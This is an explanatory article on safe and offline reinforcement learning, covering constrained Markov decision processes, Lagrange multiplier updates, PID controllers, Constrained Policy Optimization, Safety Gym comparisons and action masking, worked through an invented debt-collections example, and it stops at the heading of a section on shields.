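# Safe and offline reinforcement learning for deployed decision agents: approaches, guarantees and limits

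## What do safe and offline reinforcement learning try to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a series of decisions from the consequences of earlier ones. The system, or agent, repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number that measures the result. It tries to get a high total over time, which can mean choosing actions whose benefit comes late. Much of the research uses games and simulators, where a bad decision wastes only computing time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that companies have also used the method to set prices on a shopping site, dispatch drivers and manage hotel revenue.

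In a live business, an agent's bad decisions can harm customers, patients or machines. Safe and offline reinforcement learning both address this problem. Safe reinforcement learning sets limits on harm that the agent must stay within while it pursues its objective. Offline reinforcement learning trains the agent on records of past decisions, so it can learn without acting.

A simple example shows the difference. A department that collects unpaid debts can telephone a debtor or impose a levy, which takes money from the debtor's bank account. A call brings in $100 on average and leads to a complaint in 1% of cases, while a levy brings in $160 and leads to a complaint in 9%. The figures are invented, but the choice resembles one that New York State's tax department gave to a learning agent.

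### States, actions and returns

Researchers write the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. The state, *s*, is what the agent knows when it decides, which for a debtor might be the balance, the number of missed payments and the date of the last contact. The action, *a*, is what the agent does. The reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), is the number it receives, here the dollars collected. The state then changes to *s*′, partly by chance. "Markov" means that the state and action are assumed to contain everything needed to predict the next state and the reward. The assumption fails if, for example, debtors react differently to a second call in the same week and the state leaves out the date of the first.

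A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It can be partly random: "telephone 80% of the debtors in this state and levy the other 20%" is a policy. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted, and the standard objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\right]$$

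The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all possible random outcomes, and the subscripts number the steps, starting from 0. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and each step lasts a month, a dollar collected next month counts as 90 cents and a dollar the month after as 81 cents.

To compare two actions in the same state, the agent needs their Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. The Bellman equation links the Q-value at one step to the Q-values at the next:

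$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, with the next action *a*′ chosen by the policy. For the best possible policy, the largest Q-value in the next state takes the place of that average over next actions:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

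An algorithm that learns Q-values starts with rough guesses and adjusts them until the two sides of the equation roughly agree.

The second term can change the decision. Suppose a call brings in $100 today and keeps the debtor in contact, which is worth another $80 next month, while a levy brings in $160 today and closes the account. With a discount factor of 0.9, the call has a Q-value of 100 + 0.9 × 80, or $172, and the levy has a Q-value of $160, so the call is the better choice even though it brings in less today.

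If each case ends after one decision, the second term disappears and the levy is better by $60. This one-step problem is called a contextual bandit. The "context" is what the agent knows about the current case, and the action affects the reward from that case but not which case comes next. Rawat points out that this separates finding out which action is best now from planning actions for their effect on the future, two tasks that the full problem combines. The basic collections example is a one-step problem, which makes the arithmetic easy. But treating debtors as a contextual bandit is a modelling choice, and a poor one if this month's levy changes how the same person behaves next year.

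### Why trial and error is expensive

An agent that learns by acting has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. A common method is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action occasionally. The random choice is as likely to be a harmful action as a harmless one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most such exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions".

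Every trial the collections department runs affects somebody's money. Suppose it knows nothing about either action and assigns 10,000 debtors to calls and levies by coin toss. It should expect about 50 complaints from the calls and 450 from the levies. If it had called everyone, it would have expected 100. The experiment therefore causes around 400 extra complaints, and a levy on the wrong account is hard to put right afterwards. A much smaller trial would do less damage but would also reveal less, because harm is often rare. After 100 calls there is still a 37% chance that nobody has complained, and the department could easily conclude that calls never cause complaints.

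Other fields have less room for trials than this. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would find it hard to accept even a fully trained policy for choosing patients' tests and treatments, and that a partly trained one would be out of the question. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that a robot arm can suffer permanent damage if it exceeds its torque limit once, so even a single trial may be too many.

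The usual solution to this problem is to train the agent in a simulator. That works when engineers can describe the system well enough, as they often can for a robot arm, but people are harder to simulate. The team that built a pricing agent for Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, had no accurate simulator of the market, so according to Rawat it went from historical records to live tests. Some organisations do let agents learn on live cases, but Rawat says these agents start with policies and demand estimates from extensive offline preparation.

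### Learning from a log

Most organisations already have a log of decisions that they made for other reasons. Each entry typically holds the state, the action, the reward and the next state. An entry for the collections department might show a debtor with a $4,000 balance and two missed payments (the state), a telephone call (the action), $100 collected (the reward), and the same debtor a month later (the next state). Complaints need their own column because the department counts that harm separately from money, and the standard items have no place for it.

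The logging policy is whatever produced those decisions, whether a team of clerks, an older computer system or a mixture. The propensity is the probability that the logging policy would choose the action it took. If the department levied a random three in ten debtors of a certain kind and called the rest, each logged levy on such a debtor has a propensity of 0.3 and each logged call has a propensity of 0.7. A computer system can save propensities as it makes decisions, but clerks rarely write theirs down, so an analyst has to estimate them.

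Propensities affect what can be learned from a log. If the clerks never levied debtors with small balances, the log holds no outcome of such a levy, and a longer log from the same clerks would not contain one either. Coverage is the extent to which a log contains the states and actions that a new policy would visit.

Three terms for ways of learning are easy to confuse:

- In online learning, the agent collects new data by acting while it learns. The term has nothing to do with the internet or with speed. A system that prices goods in milliseconds with a fixed policy is not learning online.
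- In off-policy learning, the agent learns about one policy from data that a different policy produced. It may still collect more data along the way. Many game-playing agents store all their past experience, including that of their earlier and worse versions, and keep adding to the store as they train.
- In offline learning, the log is fixed before training starts and nothing enters it afterwards. The agent acts for the first time when the organisation puts it to work.

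Offline learning is therefore the extreme case of off-policy learning, in which the agent collects no new data. Older papers call it "batch" or "fully off-policy" reinforcement learning. In principle, any off-policy algorithm can run on a fixed log, but Levine and colleagues warn that many learn badly this way because they cannot test a mistaken estimate by acting on it.

### Setting a limit on harm

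A log makes it possible to learn without new trials, but it does not tell the agent which outcomes to avoid. That is the job of a constraint. The organisation chooses a harm that it can measure, such as a complaint or an overheated server, and counts it as a cost, *c*(*s*, *a*), separately from the reward. It then sets a limit, *d*, on the expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,c(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,c(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\right]\le d$$

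This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. For the one-step collections problem, the cost is 1 when a debtor complains and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the complaint rate. The department could instead subtract a sum of money from the reward each time a debtor complains, but it would have to know in advance how much to subtract. Many managers find it easier to say how many complaints they will accept, and an algorithm can work out the matching penalty during training.

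"Safe" here means only that the policy keeps within the stated limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several other definitions, including that an agent never enters a state people have labelled unsafe, and that it can always return to any state it has visited, so its errors are reversible. The CMDP definition used here is weaker than either of these. It limits an average, so a policy can meet the limit and still harm particular people. It also doesn't establish whether the limit is the right one. If a department accepts 9 complaints per 100 debtors, a policy that levies every debtor can still count as safe.

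### Origins

The two approaches developed separately. Constrained decision processes come from engineering. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on them covers, according to its publisher, Routledge, a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and uses the control of a queue as a worked example. Learning from fixed records took shape in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) computed Q-values from a set of four-item records by solving a series of ordinary prediction problems. The first problem is to predict the immediate reward, and each later one extends the prediction a step further ahead. They had described the method in an earlier paper and named it fitted Q iteration in this one. In 2015, García and Fernández brought scattered work on risk together under the heading of safe reinforcement learning and sorted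 it into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. Constraints were one of four kinds in the first group, and have since become the most common formulation, according to Kushwaha and colleagues. In their 2020 tutorial, Levine and colleagues argued for the name "offline" because "batch" already had another meaning in machine learning, and explained why the large neural networks of the day made learning from a log harder.

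### Why a policy learned from a log can still do harm

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety during deployment are different goals. Offline learning achieves the first almost by construction, because an agent cannot hurt anyone during training if it takes no actions. When García and Fernández describe deriving a policy from a teacher's recorded examples as "off-line and, hence, safe", they mean that the learning process is safe, not that the policy will be safe after launch.

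A collections department might have a log of thousands of calls and levies for every kind of debtor, with an accurate record of the money each brought in. An offline agent that maximises dollars in the one-step problem will correctly estimate that a levy brings in $60 more than a call, so it will levy everyone. Training on the log causes no complaints beyond those the clerks' levies had already caused. Once the policy is live, 10,000 debtors bring in $1.6 million instead of the $1 million that calls would have raised, and about 900 of them complain instead of about 100. The agent correctly solved the problem it was given, which set no limit on complaints.

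An agent that learns online with a limit and no log can end up with a policy that keeps the complaint rate low, but it may break the limit many times first, because it does not know at the start which action causes complaints. The limit defines an acceptable policy and the log provides evidence about what actions do, so an organisation that wants protection before and after launch needs both.

Even with both, improving on past decisions is difficult, because a policy must act differently from them to do better, and the log has the least data where the new policy differs most. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions with methods that assume new data will resemble past data. Suppose that the clerks levied only debtors with steady wages. The 9% complaint rate in the log then applies only to those debtors, and the department does not know what the rate would be among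 debtors who pay rent from the levied account.

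## How does an agent learn to respect a limit on harm?

Suppose the collections department does know its complaint rates, 1% for calls and 9% for levies, and will accept complaints from at most 3% of cases. Calling everyone stays well within the limit but collects only $100 per case. Levying everyone collects $160 per case but causes three times as many complaints as the department allows. The best policy is a mix of calls and levies. An agent can search for it by learning how large a penalty to put on complaints and maximising the money collected minus that penalty. It can also change its policy in small steps and check the predicted complaint rate at each step against the limit.

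### The best policy under a 3% limit

If the department levies a share *x* of its debtors at random and calls the rest, it collects 100 + 60*x* dollars per case and receives complaints from 1 + 8*x* percent of cases. The complaint rate reaches 3% when *x* is 0.25, so the best policy is to levy a quarter of the debtors, which collects $115 per case. For 10,000 debtors, that comes to $1.15 million and about 300 complaints.

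This policy has to involve chance. If all debtors look the same to the agent, a rule without chance must either call them all or levy them all, and only calling them all meets the limit. The best policy in larger constrained problems is often random too, whereas an ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that involves no chance, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

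If the department in this example accepted one more percentage point of complaints, it could levy another eighth of its debtors and collect another $7.50 per case. One percentage point is one complaint in every 100 cases, so the multiplier, which is the price of a complaint, is $750.

The department cannot reliably hold complaints at 3% by replacing the limit with a fixed penalty. With a penalty of λ dollars per percentage point of complaints, a call is worth 100 − λ and a levy is worth 160 − 9λ. The agent therefore levies everyone if λ is below $7.50, which leads to 9% complaints, and nobody if λ is above $7.50, which leads to 1%. At exactly $7.50 both actions are worth $92.50, so the agent has no reason to prefer a 25% share of levies to any other share. The switching point also depends on the data. If the average levy brought in $150 instead of $160, the switching point would fall to $6.25,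 and a $7 penalty would stop all levies instead of allowing them all.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports similar behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle and incurred costs for leaving a smaller safe area. It maximised its reward but incurred huge costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and when the penalty was 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

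### The limit as a linear program

In the one-step problem, the share of levies describes the whole policy. When cases last for many months, today's action also affects which states the agent will face later. The quantity that takes the place of the share is the state-action frequency, ρ(*s*, *a*), which measures how often the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*, with later visits discounted:

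$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^{2}\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\right]$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent starts in state *s* and takes action *a* there, *p*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the same probability one step later, and so on. The frequencies add up to 1. The return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form. Both are therefore linear in the frequencies, and the whole constrained problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem for which fast solvers exist:

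$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d$$

$$\text{and}\quad\sum_{a}\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}P(s\mid\bar s,\bar a)\,\rho(\bar s,\bar a)\quad\text{for every state }s$$

Here μ(*s*) is the probability of starting in state *s*, and *P* is the probability of moving to *s* after taking action *ā* in state *s̄*. The last line requires the frequencies to balance, because a debtor can only be in a state by starting there or by arriving from another state. Once the solver has found the best frequencies, the policy's probability of levying in a state is the frequency of levies in that state divided by the frequency of all actions there.

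Kushwaha and colleagues note that solvers handle this program efficiently for moderate numbers of states and actions. But the program needs the transition probabilities *P*, which a department would have to estimate, and a separate unknown for every pair of state and action. A debtor's full payment history can take too many forms for that. Large problems need a method that learns from samples, and most such methods return to penalizing cost.

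### Replacing the limit with a price

The usual way to introduce the price is to write down the Lagrangian, which is the return minus a charge for exceeding the limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-d\right)$$

For any fixed λ, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward *r* − λ*c* that any standard algorithm can work on. The dual function, *g*(λ), is the best value the agent can reach at that λ. It is never lower than the best return under the limit, because a policy that meets the limit gets its full return plus a credit for any allowance it leaves unused. In the collections example, *g* is $160 when λ is zero, $130 at $5, $115 at $7.50 and $120 at $10. The lowest value, $115, is exactly what the best policy under the limit collects.

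Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the two values always match in this way if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. Calling everyone meets the second condition here, but no policy would if the limit were 0.5%. This property, called strong duality, is not obvious because the return is neither a convex nor a concave function of the policy. In problems of that type, the lowest value of *g* can be higher than any return the agent can achieve within the limit.

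The proof relies on state-action frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are halfway between theirs, so its return and cost are halfway too. The curve of the best possible return against the limit is therefore concave, with no dents. A price is the slope of a straight line that touches the curve from above, and such a line exists for every point on a concave curve. The right price was not enough to find the right policy because one line can touch the curve at many points. In the collections example, the curve runs straight from $100 at 1% complaints to $160 at 9%. A line with a slope of $7.50 per percentage point touches it along that whole stretch, so that price fits every limit from 1% to 9% equally well.

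Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a multi-step example of the same difficulty. An agent moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them. It should spend the rest in the third, where it can never stay for two steps in a row. Choosing each available move with probability one half solves the task. But if the Lagrange multipliers for the two requirements are both too low, the agent returns to the third place every second step, which leaves too little time for the other two. If either multiplier is too high, the agent stays in one of those two forever, and at the correct multipliers all policies score the same. The agent can therefore use strong duality to find the best return, but this may not identify which policy earns it.

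Neural networks introduce another gap. Paternain and colleagues show that the error is small if the network can closely imitate every policy, but their bound on it grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. They also concede that many networks in use cannot imitate every policy, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its spread. A single bell curve cannot represent a coin toss between two very different actions. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. It learned to take the safe bridge, but could no longer learn a successful policy when the researchers made it treat each large block of the map as a single state.

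The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the probabilities are known only to lie within a range and the agent has to plan for the worst case. The two values differ in this example unless the range shrinks to a point. An organisation that wants its limit to hold under every plausible model of its customers therefore can't assume that some penalty on harm will reproduce that limit.

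### What kind of limit?

So far the limit has been on average harm, which doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. Suppose the department considers two policies. The steady policy levies a random quarter of debtors every month. The bunched policy calls everyone for three months and levies everyone in the fourth. Both collect $115 per case and lead to complaints from 3% of cases over the year, but other kinds of limit distinguish between them.

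| Kind of limit | Example | Steady policy | Bunched policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the average | At most 3% over the year | Meets it | Meets it |
| On the probability of a bad outcome | At most 5% of months with complaints above 4% | Meets it | Breaks it, in 25% of months |
| On the worst tail | At most 4% on average over the worst tenth of months | Meets it, at about 3% | Breaks it, at 9% |
| At every step | No month above 4% | Meets it | Breaks it every fourth month |

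(The table ignores chance variation. With 10,000 debtors a month, this would rarely move the steady policy's complaint rate by more than half a percentage point.)

A limit on the probability of a bad outcome doesn't account for how bad the outcome is. A month with 5% complaints and a month with 50% both count as one bad month. A limit on the tail does account for severity, usually through conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. *TRC* (2023) builds a training method around CVaR. However, the agent has to estimate CVaR from few cases. Twenty years of monthly records contain only two or three months in the worst 1%.

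The strictest kind of limit applies at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a car that must always keep a minimum distance from other vehicles and a drone that must stay between two altitudes. An agent can learn such a limit if any breach leads to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty, though engineers often use a separate run-time filter instead. This kind of limit suits harms that follow predictably from the state and the action, but not complaints from individual debtors. Even a call leads to a complaint 1% of the time, so a ban on all complaints would rule out every action the department could take.

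*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews seven common ways to define a limit on harm and shows that two of them are general enough to cover the others, either exactly or in a stricter form. When a developer calls an agent safe, it therefore helps to ask which kind of limit the agent meets.

A limit on average harm also doesn't restrict who bears it. Suppose that 2,500 of the 10,000 debtors live in one district, where a levy brings in $161 instead of $160, and that complaint rates for each action are the same everywhere. The best policy then no longer levies at random. It levies everyone in the district, a quarter of all debtors, and nobody elsewhere, which gains the department about 19 cents per case over random levies. The overall complaint rate is still 3%, but the rate in the district is 9%.

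An agent that correctly maximizes money under an overall limit uses its allowance of complaints wherever each complaint brings in the most, and a tiny difference between groups can decide where that is. The department can prevent this by setting a separate 3% limit for each district, with its own multiplier. But it has to decide in advance which groups to protect, record who belongs to them and have enough cases in each to estimate a complaint rate.

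The standard CMDP discounts costs as well as rewards, which creates another loophole. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, a complaint a year from now counts as only 0.28 of a complaint today, so a policy can meet the limit by postponing its levies. Limiting the undiscounted total cost over a fixed period avoids this.

### How multiplier updates work

An agent does not know the right price at the start, so most methods adjust it during training. A typical method repeats four steps:

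1. The agent follows its current policy for a while and records the rewards and costs.
2. It uses these records to estimate the expected cost of the policy.
3. It raises the multiplier if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, but never to less than zero.
4. It improves the policy for the penalised reward, *r* − λ*c*.

The third step is a simple formula, in which η sets the speed of the adjustment:

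$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\left(J_c(\pi_k)-d\right)\right)$$

Suppose the collections agent updates its multiplier once a month, η is 1, and the agent immediately switches to the best policy for the current price. In the first month the price of complaints is $0, so the agent levies everyone. The complaint rate is 6 percentage points over the limit, so the price rises to $6.

| Month | Price per percentage point | Policy | Complaints | New price |
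|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | Levy everyone | 9% | $6 |
| 2 | $6 | Levy everyone | 9% | $12 |
| 3 | $12 | Call everyone | 1% | $10 |
| 4 | $10 | Call everyone | 1% | $8 |
| 5 | $8 | Call everyone | 1% | $6 |
| 6 | $6 | Levy everyone | 9% | $12 |

From the second month on, the agent repeats a four-month cycle of one month of levies and three months of calls. Its long-run averages are exactly right, at $115 and 3%, but it has arrived at the bunched policy, which does not do what the department wanted in any single month.

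Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this is to be expected in general. If an agent keeps updating its multipliers and always plays a best policy for the current ones, its average cost meets the limit in the long run, and its average reward comes within a small distance of the best possible. This distance shrinks with η. But the proof covers the sequence of policies as a whole, not the policy at any one moment. If an engineer stops the collections agent at the start of month 6 and launches its current policy, the complaint rate will be 9%.

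There are two ways around this. One is to keep the multiplier running after launch. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a single policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input, so the multiplier keeps switching the agent's behaviour while it works. In their test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs. Switching may be fine for a patrolling robot, but it would give debtors the bunched policy. The other way is to average the policies from many updates. This gives the steady policy in the collections example, because levying everyone in one month out of four averages to a 25% chance of a levy. It is much less practical with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour, so the engineer would have to store every version.

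### Why the cost oscillates

Large neural networks change gradually over many updates, which avoids the sudden switches from one extreme to the other but delays the change in policy. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained an agent gradually on the task with three places, the policy changed about 8,000 training runs after the multiplier passed the switching point, and the multiplier kept rising in the meantime.

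*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the resulting oscillations with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with devices such as thermostats. The multiplier adds up all past excesses over the limit, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier therefore keeps rising while the cost is too high, and peaks when the cost comes back to the limit. It then starts to fall, but for a while it is still high enough to push the cost well below the limit.

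The collections example shows how serious this can be. Let the agent increase the share of levies, *x*, at a rate equal to the advantage of a levy at the current price, 60 − 8λ. Let the multiplier increase at α times the excess over the limit, 8*x* − 2. Combining the two gives an equation for the acceleration of *x*:

$$\ddot{x}=-8\alpha\,(8x-2)$$

This equation also describes a weight on a spring without friction, so the share of levies swings around 25% and never settles there. In other problems, curvature in the reward and the cost can damp the swings, but here both are linear in *x* and provide no damping.

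Stooke and colleagues add friction by changing the update. Their multiplier has three parts:

$$\lambda_k=\max\left(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\right)$$

- Δ is the current excess over the limit. This proportional part falls as soon as the cost starts to fall, so the total price can come down before the cost reaches the limit. In the spring equation it adds a term that opposes the movement of *x*.
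- *I* is the running total of past excesses. On its own it gives the ordinary multiplier update. The method still needs it, because it is the part that removes a small but lasting violation.
- ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. This derivative part can raise the price while the cost is still below the limit but approaching it fast.

This combination is a PID controller, one of the most common controllers in industry. Setting *K*<sub>P</sub> and *K*<sub>D</sub> to zero gives the usual method.

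In tests on simulated robots, harm overshot its limit or oscillated in most of the tasks under the usual update. In a hard task with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional part damped the oscillations at all four harm limits tested, and the derivative part prevented overshoot. Updating the ordinary multiplier faster could also remove the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

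If all rewards are ten times larger, the right multiplier is too, and settings that worked before may fail. Stooke and colleagues therefore also rescaled the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part. Training then went almost identically when rewards were ten times larger or smaller.

*Saute RL* (2022) compared the PID multiplier with an ordinary one on several tasks and found no significant difference, even after a lot of tuning. Control theory convincingly explains why costs oscillate, but the benefit of the PID correction seems to depend on the task and the settings.

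### Constrained Policy Optimization

A multiplier increases in response to violations, so the agent usually has to break the limit before the penalty is large enough to prevent further violations. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training near or below the limit.

CPO works with the cost advantage of an action, *A*<sub>c</sub>, which is how much more cost the action leads to than the current policy does on average in the same state. Each update has three parts:

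1. The agent collects data with its current policy and estimates its cost and the advantages of the actions.
2. For any candidate policy, it predicts the cost by adding the candidate's average cost advantage, divided by 1 − γ, to the current cost.
3. Among candidates whose predicted cost is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It considers only candidates that are similar to the current policy.

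The third part measures similarity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average divergence must be at most δ. Researchers call the set of policies that satisfy this limit the trust region, because the predictions are trustworthy only near the current policy.

Suppose the collections agent currently levies 10% of debtors and so has a complaint rate of 1.8%. The cost advantage of a levy is 7.2 percentage points, and that of a call is −0.8. For a candidate that levies 25%, the predicted complaint rate is 1.8 + 0.25 × 7.2 − 0.75 × 0.8, which is exactly 3%. The agent cannot move there in one step because, if δ is 0.01, the trust region only allows it to raise the share of levies from 10% to about 14.5%. It will reach 25% after a few more updates without breaking the limit on the way.

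The prediction is exact here because each case ends after one decision. In a longer problem, a new policy also changes which states the agent visits, and the prediction still uses the states that the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the damage that this error can do:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\;\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ at zero, the second term disappears, which matches the example. But with γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, it equals 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy. To reduce the possible excess to 1, the agent would need a δ about 20,000 times smaller and would learn extremely slowly. Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that never breaks the limit,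 but they don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

The working version of CPO also departs from the theory. It uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, all estimated from a limited sample. It then checks the proposed step against the same sample and shortens it if necessary. A policy can pass this check and still break the limit, in which case CPO makes an update that reduces cost and ignores reward. The bound does not cover this version because it assumes that the agent solves the original problem exactly.

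For this reason, Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin. In most of their experiments, the agent had to limit the actual cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. With this margin, CPO kept the cost close to the limit for three types of simulated robot. An ordinary multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In one task, the cost seemed to be under control until the four-legged robot learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then rose too fast for the multiplier to keep up. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

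CPO is still a common starting point for new methods. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents CPO's trust-region update as background for its own. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a 2025 method from Milosevic and colleagues that builds the cost into the measure of distance between policies. This makes the agent more cautious as it nears the limit. The policy can still become unsafe, and the agent then switches to reducing cost, as in CPO.

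### Comparisons on simulated robots

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. As Stooke and colleagues describe it, a robot moves around an open floor towards a goal and incurs a cost whenever it touches a hazard. The hazards are in different places in each run and often lie on the way to the goal. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, and each run lasts 1,000 steps.

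In the first comparison on Safety Gym, simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better, according to Stooke and colleagues. This differs from what Achiam and colleagues found in 2017 on their own tasks, and suggests that CPO's advantage does not carry over reliably to new tasks.

*Saute RL* gives a more detailed comparison on a Safety Gym task in which a car-like robot drives to a goal. It reports both the average and the tail of the cost, measured on data from training.

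| Method | Task score | Average cost | Cost that 10% of runs reach or exceed | Cost that 1% of runs reach or exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Multiplier with a CVaR limit | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The task scores differ little compared with their spread from run to run, so the methods differ mainly in cost. CPO and the two multiplier methods with average limits reduced the average cost somewhat, but their worst runs were about as bad as those of an agent with no limit. Of the three, the PID multiplier had the lowest average cost but the highest cost in the worst 1%. Limiting the tail instead of the average made a much larger difference.

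The paper introduces Sauté, which adds the cost allowance left in the current run to the state so that the agent can see it. Sauté has the best results in the table, but its average cost is still 0.22. If at least 99% of runs had no cost, the rest must have cost at least 22 on average. Sauté's developers made the comparison on one simulated task, so it is better evidence that a low average can hide very costly runs than it is of which method is best.

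For a live business, the harm done during training matters as well as the harm done by the final policy, because both affect real people. Stooke and colleagues therefore add up the amount by which harm exceeds the limit at each update over the whole of training. Adding the proportional part to the multiplier reduced this total in all four tasks they plotted, over a wide range of settings. But some of their training runs lasted more than 40 million steps. A department with 10,000 debtors a month would need over 300 years to make that many decisions, and it would be breaking its limit for part of that time. Methods of this kind need a simulator, unless the agent can learn the limit from a log or explore in a way that avoids violations from the start.

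### Limits in the training of language models

Developers also use constrained reinforcement learning to train language models, where a reply can be both helpful and harmful. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, as a representative method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgements of replies provide the reward. Safe RLHF separates those judgements into a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness, and a multiplier rises when replies are too harmful on average and falls when they are not. Because the limit applies to the average across all requests, a model can meet it and still give harmful replies to one rare kind of request, just as the collections agent could meet its 3% limit by levying a single district.

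## Can a run-time check stop unsafe actions?

A policy trained with a constraint can still violate it in some states, as *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) notes for robots. An organisation can therefore add a run-time filter, which checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks or changes unsafe ones. Designs range from a short list of rules to a forecast of how close each action would bring the system to a limit.

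### Rules that remove forbidden actions

The simplest filter is a list of rules. The collections department might forbid levies within 30 days of a first notice, and many legal rules have this form. Before each decision, a program removes the forbidden actions and the agent chooses from the rest. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this action masking. If φ(*s*, *a*) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked policy is

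$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of calling a debtor, a 20% chance of sending a letter and a 30% chance of imposing a levy. If a rule forbids the levy, the program divides the other two probabilities by 0.7, which gives 71% for the call and 29% for the letter. An agent that uses Q-values picks the permitted action with the highest value. It must also leave out forbidden actions when it estimates the value of the next state, or its estimates will include money from levies it can never impose.

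Masking works well here because the date of the notice is on file and the rule forbids the levy itself. A rule is harder to write for an action that does no harm now but makes harm unavoidable later.

### Shields built from a formal model

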